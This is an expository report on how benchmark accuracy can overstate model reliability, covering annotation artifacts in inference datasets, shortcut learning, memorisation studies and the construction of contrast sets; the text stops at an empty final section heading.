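# Why benchmark accuracy can overstate reliability, and what contrast sets reveal

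## What a benchmark score measures and what a contrast set adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. For example, a model might have to decide from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, or solve a school arithmetic problem. Each item has a gold label, the answer that the dataset's makers treat as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. People deciding whether to use a model mostly care about its reliability, which is how dependably it behaves correctly across the inputs and conditions of actual use.

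Critics of benchmarks argue that accuracy can greatly overstate reliability, because test data leave out many of the inputs that a model meets in use. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose a partial remedy in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They edit an existing test item slightly so that a different answer becomes correct, then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The original item and its edited versions together form a contrast set.

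### What the random split guarantees

For most of the history of machine learning, researchers made a test set by shuffling a collection of labelled examples and setting part of it aside. They trained the model on the larger part and reported its accuracy on the rest. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) with respect to the training data. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a test set is i.i.d. when the same mechanism generates the examples in both parts and the same mechanism samples them.

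A model in training picks up whatever correlations help it predict the label, and it has no built-in way to distinguish correlations that belong to the task from those that happen to hold in the dataset. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the test result is still a reasonable estimate when the training and test sets come from one distribution, because every correlation that held in training appears again in the test with the same characteristics. Shuffling the data before splitting it meets that condition, so the accuracy is a fair forecast for further items from the same source. But a correlation peculiar to the dataset helps the model as much in the test as in training, so it can't be detected from the score.

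Let $D$ be the distribution that the items come from. Researchers want to know the probability that the model errs on a fresh item from $D$. Nobody knows $D$, so they estimate this probability with the share of errors on a finite test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how far this estimate can be trusted. They rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks from the same sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could. With 10,000 new images for ImageNet, the larger benchmark, chance should have changed a model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, and they attributed the drop to small differences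 in how people had selected the pictures. For ImageNet, $D$ therefore covers only photographs from one website that also passed one particular round of human selection.

In this report, "in-distribution accuracy" means accuracy on items from the same source as the training data, collected by the same procedure. Using it to predict performance in deployment requires assuming that the inputs in deployment, and the correct answers given those inputs, follow the same distributions as in the training data. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) state this assumption explicitly.

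### Fixed question lists

Today's language models are mostly tested differently. They learn from enormous quantities of text, then answer a fixed list of questions that has no training set of its own. Part of the reasoning above still applies to these tests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Under this assumption, a model that answers a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions correctly has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. A model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of just under one percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. With 4,000 questions, the interval is half as wide. But the interval applies only to accuracy on the population the questions were drawn from. If that population lacks some kind of question, drawing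 more questions from it narrows the interval, but the score still doesn't measure how the model does on the missing kind.

The condition often fails. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks, at least in part. Another 12.3% used only material that was easy to get, and a further 27.0% used such material for some of their items. They give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on old AIME papers would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

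When a benchmark has no matching training set, correlations in the model's training data may not recur in the test, and the questions may not be new to the model. Sculley's group, who worked at the competition platform Kaggle, report that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. Such leakage can inflate a score by itself, but it is separate from the problem contrast sets address, which is that benchmarks leave out some of the inputs a task covers. That problem can arise even without a matching training set, as long as the task is broader than the benchmark and a model can do well on the benchmark without being able to do the whole task.

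### The picture in two dimensions

Gardner and colleagues explain their proposal with a drawing of a plane. Each point is a possible input, and its colour shows the correct answer. The line between the colours is intricate because the task is hard. They call this line the decision boundary. A model's answers also define a boundary, which ideally matches the correct one.

Now suppose the people who collect the data miss whole regions of the plane, perhaps because a few writers produced most of the examples and kept reusing the same phrasings. These regions are systematic gaps, which are kinds of input that belong to the task but are absent, or nearly absent, from the dataset. The remaining points fall into simpler clumps, and a much simpler line separates them. A random split divides these points between training and testing, so the test set has the same gaps as the training set. The simple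 line gets almost every test point right, but it is wrong across large parts of the plane that the test set doesn't cover.

Filling every gap in the data would solve this, but Gardner's group consider that hopeless for language because the possible variations are endless. Instead, they choose a test item, called the pivot, and add new points close to it. If the true boundary between answers passes nearby, some of the new points fall on the other side and need a different answer, but a model that has learned a simpler boundary will keep giving the original answer. Repeating this around many pivots produces a new evaluation set.

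The neighbourhood of a pivot $x$ is the set of all inputs $x'$, with their correct answers $y'$, that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A contrast set is any sample from that neighbourhood, usually chosen so that $y'$ differs from the pivot's answer. This definition requires a way to measure distance between inputs, but there is no agreed way to do so for sentences. In practice, experts on the dataset judge which edits count as small and decide which ones to make. The geometry is therefore an analogy, and Gardner's group concede that it does not correspond directly to how experts perceive their data.

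It also matters that the edits are small. Each one changes the right answer but leaves most of the sentence in place, including any cue a model may have been using instead of understanding the sentence.

In one example from a dataset about the order of events, the pivot reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The model has to say which came first, the following or the picking. The picking came first, but replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. A rule that ignores that word gives both sentences the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Tested on the pivot alone, the rule has an even chance of being right. Gardner et al. also include a revision that moves the "once" clause to the front of the sentence without changing the order of events, so a model cannot pass by reversing its answer whenever the text changes. To pass,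 it must be right on every item in the set, including the pivot. Contrast consistency is the share of sets that a model passes.

### Similar tests

Researchers have several other ways of going beyond a standard test set, and the names are easy to confuse.

Adversarial examples began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for barely perceptible changes to a picture that would maximise a network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as small but deliberately worst-case. The changes don't alter what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same even though the model's answer changes. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied the idea to text by adding a distracting sentence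 to the end of a passage. Their main method tried several candidate sentences on the model and kept the most damaging, though a milder variant picked one at random without using any model.

Jia and Liang also call a model oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, and overstable if it fails to detect that a small change has altered the meaning. Paraphrase tests measure oversensitivity. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that most models' answers varied with the wording, while some of the more consistent models had low accuracy. Contrast sets mainly test for overstability, and a model can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other.

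A challenge set is built to test a suspected weakness in models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models asked whether one sentence follows from another were relying on crude rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences share the same words. They built a set with many examples where those rules give the wrong answer, and models of the time did very poorly on it. To make a contrast set, researchers instead edit items already in the test set, then score each original and its edited versions as a group.

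Fresh test sets consist of new items rather than edited versions of old ones. When their makers reuse the original source and procedure, as Recht and colleagues did, the new set is likely to have the same gaps as the original. Items from a new source may fill some of those gaps, but nobody controls which ones.

| Test | What its makers edit | Does the correct answer change? | Do they consult a model? |
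|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | An existing test item, slightly, by expert judgement | Usually | No, apart from a few early trials |
| Adversarial example | An existing item, with a change meant to cause an error | No | Usually |
| Paraphrase test | The wording of an existing item | No | Not to select failures |
| Challenge set | Often nothing; they write new items around a suspected weakness | Depends on the design | Usually not, but a guess about models guides them |
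| Test set from a new source | Nothing; they collect new items | Does not apply | No |

Some papers use these terms differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, Sanwal (2024) automatically replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms and called the result a contrast set, although the edits were meant to preserve the meaning and therefore the gold label. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small language model, fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. This is at most evidence of oversensitivity, and even that evidence may not be clean, because one substitution changed the meaning by replacing "talks" with "babbles". Sanwal concludes that models are too stable when meaning changes, but an experiment with meaning-preserving edits cannot show that. Readers of a "contrast set" result should check whether the edits changed the correct answers.

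### The argument in four premises

The case against reading accuracy as reliability has four steps.

1. A benchmark score covers only the distribution that its items came from.
2. That distribution has systematic gaps.
3. Models can score well by shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answers on the test data without the ability the test is meant to measure, and these shortcuts fail in the gaps.
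4. Real use falls into the gaps.

A benchmark score can therefore overstate how reliably a model will behave. This claim is independent of the claim that contrast sets expose the failure.

The first premise is close to a matter of definition. The second is an empirical claim about each dataset, and repeating the test does nothing to settle it: as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score again and again while systematically under-covering its subject. (Test theorists call that repeatability "reliability", which is a different sense from the one used here.)

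Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore have used any of three rules: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three would pass an i.i.d. test, in which the test pictures follow the same patterns as the training pictures, so the test can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and when the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing. This example shows that a model can get a good score by using a shortcut, but not how often this happens in real datasets, through annotation artifacts for example.

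The fourth premise is that deployment does not resemble training. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) gives some early support for this. Across a varied group of language tasks, scores on random splits consistently overestimated how well models would do on new samples of data. However, the comparison does not isolate the cause, and testing on new samples of research data still differs from having people use a product.

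Arithmetic shows how the last two premises depend on each other. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the benchmark, $b$ its accuracy in the gaps, and $g$ the share of real requests that fall into them. If the remaining requests resemble the benchmark, accuracy in use is $(1-g)a + gb$, and the score overstates it by $g(a-b)$. If a model scores 95% on the benchmark and 50% in the gaps, and one request in five falls into a gap, its accuracy in use is 86%. If only one in a hundred does, the overstatement is less than half a point, which is too little to matter for many purposes.

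A contrast set gives evidence about $b$, but only for the part of the gaps close to existing test items. It gives no evidence about $g$, because the experts who write the edits choose them to probe the boundary, regardless of how often anyone would send such inputs. Passing a contrast set also doesn't establish that $b$ is high. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's boundary is wrong near that pivot, but no one can label every input near a pivot, so a model that passes may still be wrong at a nearby point the experts did not try.

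## How gaps enter test data and how models exploit them

The clearest evidence of gaps comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model reads sentence A and then sentence B, called the hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if B must be true given A, "contradiction" if B must be false, and "neutral" if A leaves the matter open. Without sentence A, the model should have little basis for choosing a label, because a hypothesis such as "a cat is sleeping" follows from some descriptions and contradicts others.

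### What the crowd workers wrote

SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has about 550,000 pairs. Sentence A comes from a Flickr photo caption, and crowd workers wrote three versions of sentence B for each caption, one per label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this procedure pushed the workers towards a few quick ways of writing sentence B. Some of these may have come from the instructions. Their examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

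The workers' own sentences follow similar patterns. True sentences tend to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral sentences often add a purpose that nobody could check against the picture, which makes them longer. Their median length is nine words, while 60% of the true sentences have seven or fewer. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate something or to say that the people in the photograph are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many of the photographs show dogs, which probably explains why so many false sentences mention a cat. Gururangan's group call such patterns annotation artifacts. They result from how people produced the data, and they happen to predict the gold label.

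In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly single words predict a label in SNLI. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times in their count, 88% of them in contradictions, and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions. In the contrast-set paper, Gardner and colleagues note that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment items in SNLI's training or test set. People can write true sentences about sleeping cats, but the dataset has hardly any, so this is a systematic gap in the sense used above.

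### Answering without sentence A

If sentence B carries such traces, a classifier should be able to predict the label from B alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only B's words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

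Guessing alone gets about a third of the items right, so the 67% doesn't mean that artifacts give away two thirds of them. If a share $k$ of the items contain a decisive cue and the classifier guesses on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/3 = 0.67$, so $k$ is about one half. That is still a lot for a task meant to test the relation between two sentences.

Poliak and colleagues ran a neural classifier on ten inference datasets, again without sentence A. It beat the commonest label on six of them and gained nothing on the other four. These are some of their results:

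| Dataset | Where sentence B came from | Accuracy from B alone | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote it | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers wrote it | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Software swapped one word of sentence A | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
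| MPE | Simplified picture captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gains were largest where people had written B to fit a label, but datasets built without such writers can have the same problem. In FN+, many of the word swaps produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", and these were mostly the items where B doesn't follow. Poliak's group read 100 items that the classifier had labelled correctly. Of the 50 labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 labelled "not entailed", so the classifier seems to have been using grammaticality to predict the label.

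In SPR, by contrast, the sentences state properties of the participants in an event, for instance that experts were sentient or that a campaign was sentient. The classifier got both right, and nobody needs sentence A to do so. Both answers follow from knowledge about the world, which Poliak and colleagues distinguish from quirks of the dataset. So a high score from partial input shows that the benchmark doesn't test what its makers intended, but finding out why requires looking at the items.

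### Individual habits and shared ones

A few people often write most of a dataset, so a model might learn their habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this with BERT, a strong language model of the time, on MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. When the input included the writer's identity, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be chance. BERT could often identify the writer without being given this information. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines the share of a writer's items that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right).

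A random split puts questions by the same writers in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues instead split the data so that no writer in the test set had contributed to the training set. For all five groups of occasional OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The 23-point drop was measured on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is imprecise. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

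The researchers also tested whether the unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions. For each of the five most productive writers in each dataset, they moved between 10% and 30% of that writer's test items into the training set, keeping its size the same. If the questions were inherently harder, accuracy on the remaining ones should have stayed low. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA it rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked exposure to how these people wrote. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed.

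MultiNLI had 380 writers, yet a model can predict many of its labels from sentence B alone. This suggests that its artifacts come mainly from habits the writers shared, perhaps because they all followed the same instructions. New writers given those instructions would probably produce the same artifacts, so using different writers for the training and test sets, as Geva's group recommends, helps with gaps caused by individual writers' habits but not with those caused by shared habits.

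### Why no single word should predict the label

So far, "artifact" has meant a correlation that looks wrong to the researcher. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general rule. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, 0 and 1, and $x_i = 1$ meaning that word $i$ is present, this requires

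$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } i.$$

Their reason is that meaning depends on how words combine. A competent speaker wouldn't judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. If a model can judge reviews that way, it has learned something about how people happen to write them.

The word "amazing" does occur more often in favourable reviews, and Gardner and colleagues agree that a system built only to sort film reviews should use it. They call the correlation spurious only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. A score that rests partly on "amazing" can therefore still predict fairly well how a system will do on similar reviews, but it isn't evidence of general understanding.

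The paper also models how biased writing produces such correlations. Imagine a person drawing items from a pool in which the rule above holds. Whenever an item contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Half of the "amazing" items in the pool are positive, and all of these survive. The other half are negative, and a share $1-r$ of them survives. Among the items that end up in the dataset, the share of "amazing" items with a positive label is therefore

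$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Gardner's group offer the model as an approximation of how biased writing affects the data, not as a description of how anyone writes. With $r = 0.2$, a fairly mild bias, 55.6% of the items that contain "amazing" are labeled positive. Collecting more data by the same procedure doesn't change that figure.

More data does make the bias easier to detect. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences has the positive label, the test statistic is

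$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

For $\hat{p} = 0.556$, $z$ is 1.1 after 100 occurrences, 3.5 after 1,000 and 11.1 after 10,000. Testing one word at the 1% level requires a $z$ of about 2.3. But SNLI contains some 28,000 different words, and testing all of them at that level would produce around 280 false positives. The researchers therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which raises the required $z$ to about 5. In this example, "amazing" would reach that value after roughly 2,000 occurrences.

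Many SNLI words exceed the test's threshold, including very common ones that are only weakly correlated with one label. "For" and "to" are the strongest indicators of "neutral" by this measure, and "there" is the strongest for "entailment". Earlier searches missed words like these because they ranked words by how lopsided their labels were. In a large enough dataset, however, the test will flag even correlations that are too weak to matter.

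To test whether the flagged words affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. On SNLI, words with a high $z$ raised the model's probability for the associated label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with words with a low $z$. On RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. The models had clearly learned the correlations. But real test items have two full sentences, which might lead a model to override a cue it uses when it sees only one word.

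### An available shortcut may go unused

The same doubt applies to the classifiers that saw only sentence B. They had to use the artifacts because they had nothing else. A model that reads both sentences might ignore the artifacts and do the inference properly, and we can't tell from the 67% whether it does.

A low score from partial input is just as hard to interpret, because a better classifier might find cues that the first one missed. The four datasets on which Poliak's classifier showed no gain may have artifacts too. Contrast sets have the same limit, since passing one proves little. Gardner and colleagues, who proposed contrast sets, refer to Feng and colleagues (2019) for a detailed discussion.

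Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models use the cues by dividing each test set into "easy" items, which their B-only classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time, which read both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy items and only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set, they scored 85% to 88% on the easy items and 56% to 64% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts.

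That slightly overstates the results. A model that only copied the B-only classifier would score zero on the hard items, because the researchers chose items that the classifier got wrong. These models got around 70% of the hard items right on SNLI, so they did much more than copy it. The hard items may also contain more difficult inferences. But the split does show that the overall score hides two very different levels of performance, and that the higher one is on the items that need no inference. A dataset's makers can't fix this by deleting the easy items. If they remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

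HANS, the challenge set by McCoy and colleagues, gives a much more direct answer, because it uses complete, grammatical pairs and predicts which mistakes a shortcut will cause. It targets three related rules for answering "entailment":

- Say yes if all of B's words occur in A. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- Say yes if B is an unbroken stretch of A. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
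- Say yes if B is a complete grammatical unit within A. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

MultiNLI's training set favors these rules. McCoy's group found 2,158 pairs that fit the first rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in A that is missing from B, so a model could handle them by adding a second shortcut ("a negation only in A means contradiction") while keeping the first.

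The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, and tested them on 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The models were almost always right when a rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would have given 50%. They labeled nearly every pair "entailment", which is the answer the rules give. If the sentences had simply been too difficult, the models would also have made mistakes where the rules gave the right answer.

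BERT did somewhat better than the others, but unevenly. It got 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" right, where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and 0% of the pairs in which the subject and object had changed places. Other research had shown that BERT did well on a grammatical task that requires distinguishing subjects from objects, so it had apparently learned the distinction but wasn't using it here. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, the failures became less severe, so the gap in MultiNLI caused much of the problem. This is good evidence for the third premise for models trained on a dataset's own training set.

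### Large language models and remembered answers

Current language models usually aren't trained specifically on the dataset used to test them, so they have less opportunity to learn its quirks. But if test items leak into their training data, they can also score well by recalling the answers, without making the intended inference or using a shortcut. Distinguishing recall from shortcuts takes some care.

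Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tested for memorization by deleting the question from problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic in which the last sentence usually states what to work out. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The deleted sentence asked how much profit he made. With the questions deleted, each of 13 models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 37% of the problems. GPT-4o scored highest, at 36.6%, down from 96.3% on the original problems. The researchers suggest that the models may be relying on memory or on matching patterns, and note that the reasoning in the correct answers was the same as for the original problems.

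But most people who read about Josh would guess that the question is about his profit. The study didn't test models on newly written problems with the question removed, or compare their answers with human guesses, so it can't separate recall from sensible guessing. The scores give some support to guessing. Each of the 13 models kept between 30% and 40% of its original score, whether it was a small open model or OpenAI's o3, as we would expect if about a third of the problems make their question obvious. Recall would more likely vary with each developer's training data, although widely copied web pages could have reduced this variation.

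In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once by describing the main things in the question instead of naming them. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the descriptive versions. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording.

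This design is weak. Rewording can make any question harder or spoil it, and the paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's versions. It also lacks a set of new questions reworded in the same way, which would show how much accuracy falls when models can't have memorized the questions. GPT-4o's score rose by nearly nine points on its own paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. That looks more like a fault in running or scoring the test than a true measure of the model's ability. The average drop for the second kind of rewording is 7.0 points when calculated by model but 11.5 when calculated by subject, though both should cover the same answers.

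The other parts of the study have similar problems. A web search found 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions online together with their answers, so exposure is quite likely. But the researchers estimated how much this raised scores by multiplying accuracy and exposure by a fixed 0.4, rather than measuring it. The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, depends largely on whether models could fill in a missing word or answer option. For missing words, the researchers compare the models' success with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, a baseline that anyone who understands the rest of the sentence will beat.

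Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, include the control that the other two studies lack. They tested eight language models on inference pairs after deleting every noun, which leaves many of the pairs difficult or impossible for a person to label. To compare models, they calculated how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

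where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, one third for three labels. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI pairs and had an $R$ of 70, so it still got about 73% right without any nouns. (Damaged text also made some models give nearly everything the same label, and where possible the researchers corrected for this.)

All the models that answer directly kept between 36% and 70% of their MultiNLI performance, and a fine-tuned older model kept 72%. On ANLI, they kept only 14% to 29%. For ANLI, people wrote sentences meant to fool strong models, which removes many of the usual cues but not all of them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a model could get 51.0% on the first round from sentence B alone. ANLI is also harder in general, so the contrast with MultiNLI is only suggestive.

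If memory explained the results, damaging the items should have lowered accuracy less when their text was in a model's training data. OLMo's makers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search for each item's sentence A. They found it for over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MultiNLI's, the opposite of what memory would predict. They then compared found and unfound items in 80 ways across the four open models. Seven differences were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and some favored the found items while others favored the unfound ones. However, the search would have missed reworded copies, and it covered the data for an earlier version of OLMo.

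The study's strongest evidence comes from new sentence pairs that no tested model could have memorised. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write sentence B. Those models imitated MultiNLI's style for 168 pairs and followed instructions to avoid the well-known cues for 148 others. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested this way. Cues in the small words can produce this pattern, but memorisation can't.

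These results also have limits. The cue-free sentences are longer than the others, so the two sets differ in more than their cues, and only one volunteer checked the label for most pairs. On the original MultiNLI items, the models that run on their providers' servers didn't show a consistent advantage where sentence B gives the label away. These models may have memorised some of MultiNLI, but nobody outside those companies knows what they were trained on. Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI (38% and 43%), but this result is based on 400 items per benchmark.

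A model that relies on "not" when the nouns are missing may still do the inference properly when they are present. The best indication comes from the intact versions of the new pairs. The eight models scored between 98% and 100% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and between 93% and 98% on the cue-free ones. Each model scored one to five points lower without the cues, which is within sampling error for most of them and far smaller than the drop on HANS in 2019. But the new pairs are so easy that every model scored close to 100%, which leaves little room for a larger gap.

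## How contrast sets are built and what they found

HANS and the new Wikipedia pairs consist of sentences written specially for the test, whereas contrast sets reuse existing test items with small edits.

### Earlier uses of small edits

Linguists have long compared items that differ in only one respect. A minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat", which shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. Gardner and colleagues cite Kenneth Pike's *Phonemics* (1946) for the term. In 2011, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests machines on pairs of sentences. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Here "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase.

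In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit existing items in a similar way. The workers revised film reviews to reverse the verdict, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI pairs, they rewrote one of the two sentences to fit a different label. Revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence about four, and the whole study cost $10,778.

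A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on 1,700 of the original reviews, got 80% of the original test reviews right but only 51% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT, the strongest model tested, got 87.4% of the original reviews right and 82.2% of the revised ones. On inference, however, the accuracy of BERT trained on all of SNLI fell from 90.4% to 74.3% when workers had changed sentence B and to 54.3% when they had changed sentence A.

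The changes to sentence A also show what happens to a classifier that reads only B. Kaushik's group trained one that got 69.0% of the original pairs right, which looked like moderate skill. In the revised data, each B appears twice, with new versions of A that make the other two labels correct. Whenever the classifier gives B its original label, it gets both revised pairs wrong. In the other 31% of cases, its answer is right for exactly one of the two. It should therefore get about half of 31%, or 15.5%, of the revised pairs right. It got 15.4%, far below the one third expected from random guessing.

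### The procedure

Gardner and colleagues turned such edits into a general way of extending a test set. They recommend that a dataset's makers do the following, ideally before releasing it:

1. List the phenomena that the dataset should test.
2. Sample pivots from the test set.
3. Edit each pivot slightly, using the list as a guide, so that the correct answer usually changes.
4. Label the edited items.

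The editors shouldn't look at a model's answers while they work, because this would bias the edits towards that model's peculiarities. Gardner's group allow a few trial edits with a model beforehand, to find out which phenomena are worth the time. They also advise against using crowd workers, who may not fully understand a dataset's purpose.

One of the ten datasets, a set of IMDb film reviews, lets us compare experts with crowd workers. The experts edited reviews that Kaushik's crowd workers had also edited, and used the same BERT setup. BERT's accuracy was 9.6 points lower on the experts' edits than on the original reviews. In Kaushik's results, a BERT model with nearly the same accuracy on the original reviews lost 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits. The comparison is approximate because the two research groups trained their models separately, but it suggests that experts find more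 of a model's mistakes.

DROP shows how the list of phenomena guides the editing. It contains questions about Wikipedia passages that should require counting, sorting or arithmetic, but the crowd workers who wrote them left several patterns. "2" is the commonest answer to "How many" questions. When a question asks which of two events came first, the events usually appear in the same order as in the passage. Many questions don't need several steps of reasoning at all. The researchers made three kinds of edit:

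- **Adding a reasoning step.** Questions about American football often had several steps, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths. Questions about wars and census results usually didn't, so the editors added steps to them, following patterns common in the training data.
- **Reversing part of the meaning.** "Shortest" became "longest", "later" became "earlier", and a question asking how many countries did something became one asking which countries did.
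- **Changing the order of events.** The editors swapped the events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or changed their dates so that the other one came first.

Gardner's group say that a contrast set should test what the dataset was originally meant to test, only more thoroughly, and should not introduce new challenges. Adding reasoning steps to questions about census passages comes close to breaking that rule, because the original questions about those passages rarely had such steps.

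Editing for grammar takes more care. A dependency parser is a program that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", because the commanders are the people to talk to. In "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded", because it describes how they made the demand. The sentences are identical up to "with", so a parser needs the words that follow to find the right link.

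The researchers searched four collections of parsed English sentences for phrases like this and replaced the noun phrase after the preposition. Only a small fraction of the sentences allowed it. They couldn't use phrases that began with "of", for instance, because "of" nearly always attaches to a noun. They also had to find a replacement that sounded natural, then redo the grammatical labels. The attachment moves from a verb to a noun in half of the 150 pairs, and from a noun to a verb in the other half.

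### Results on ten datasets

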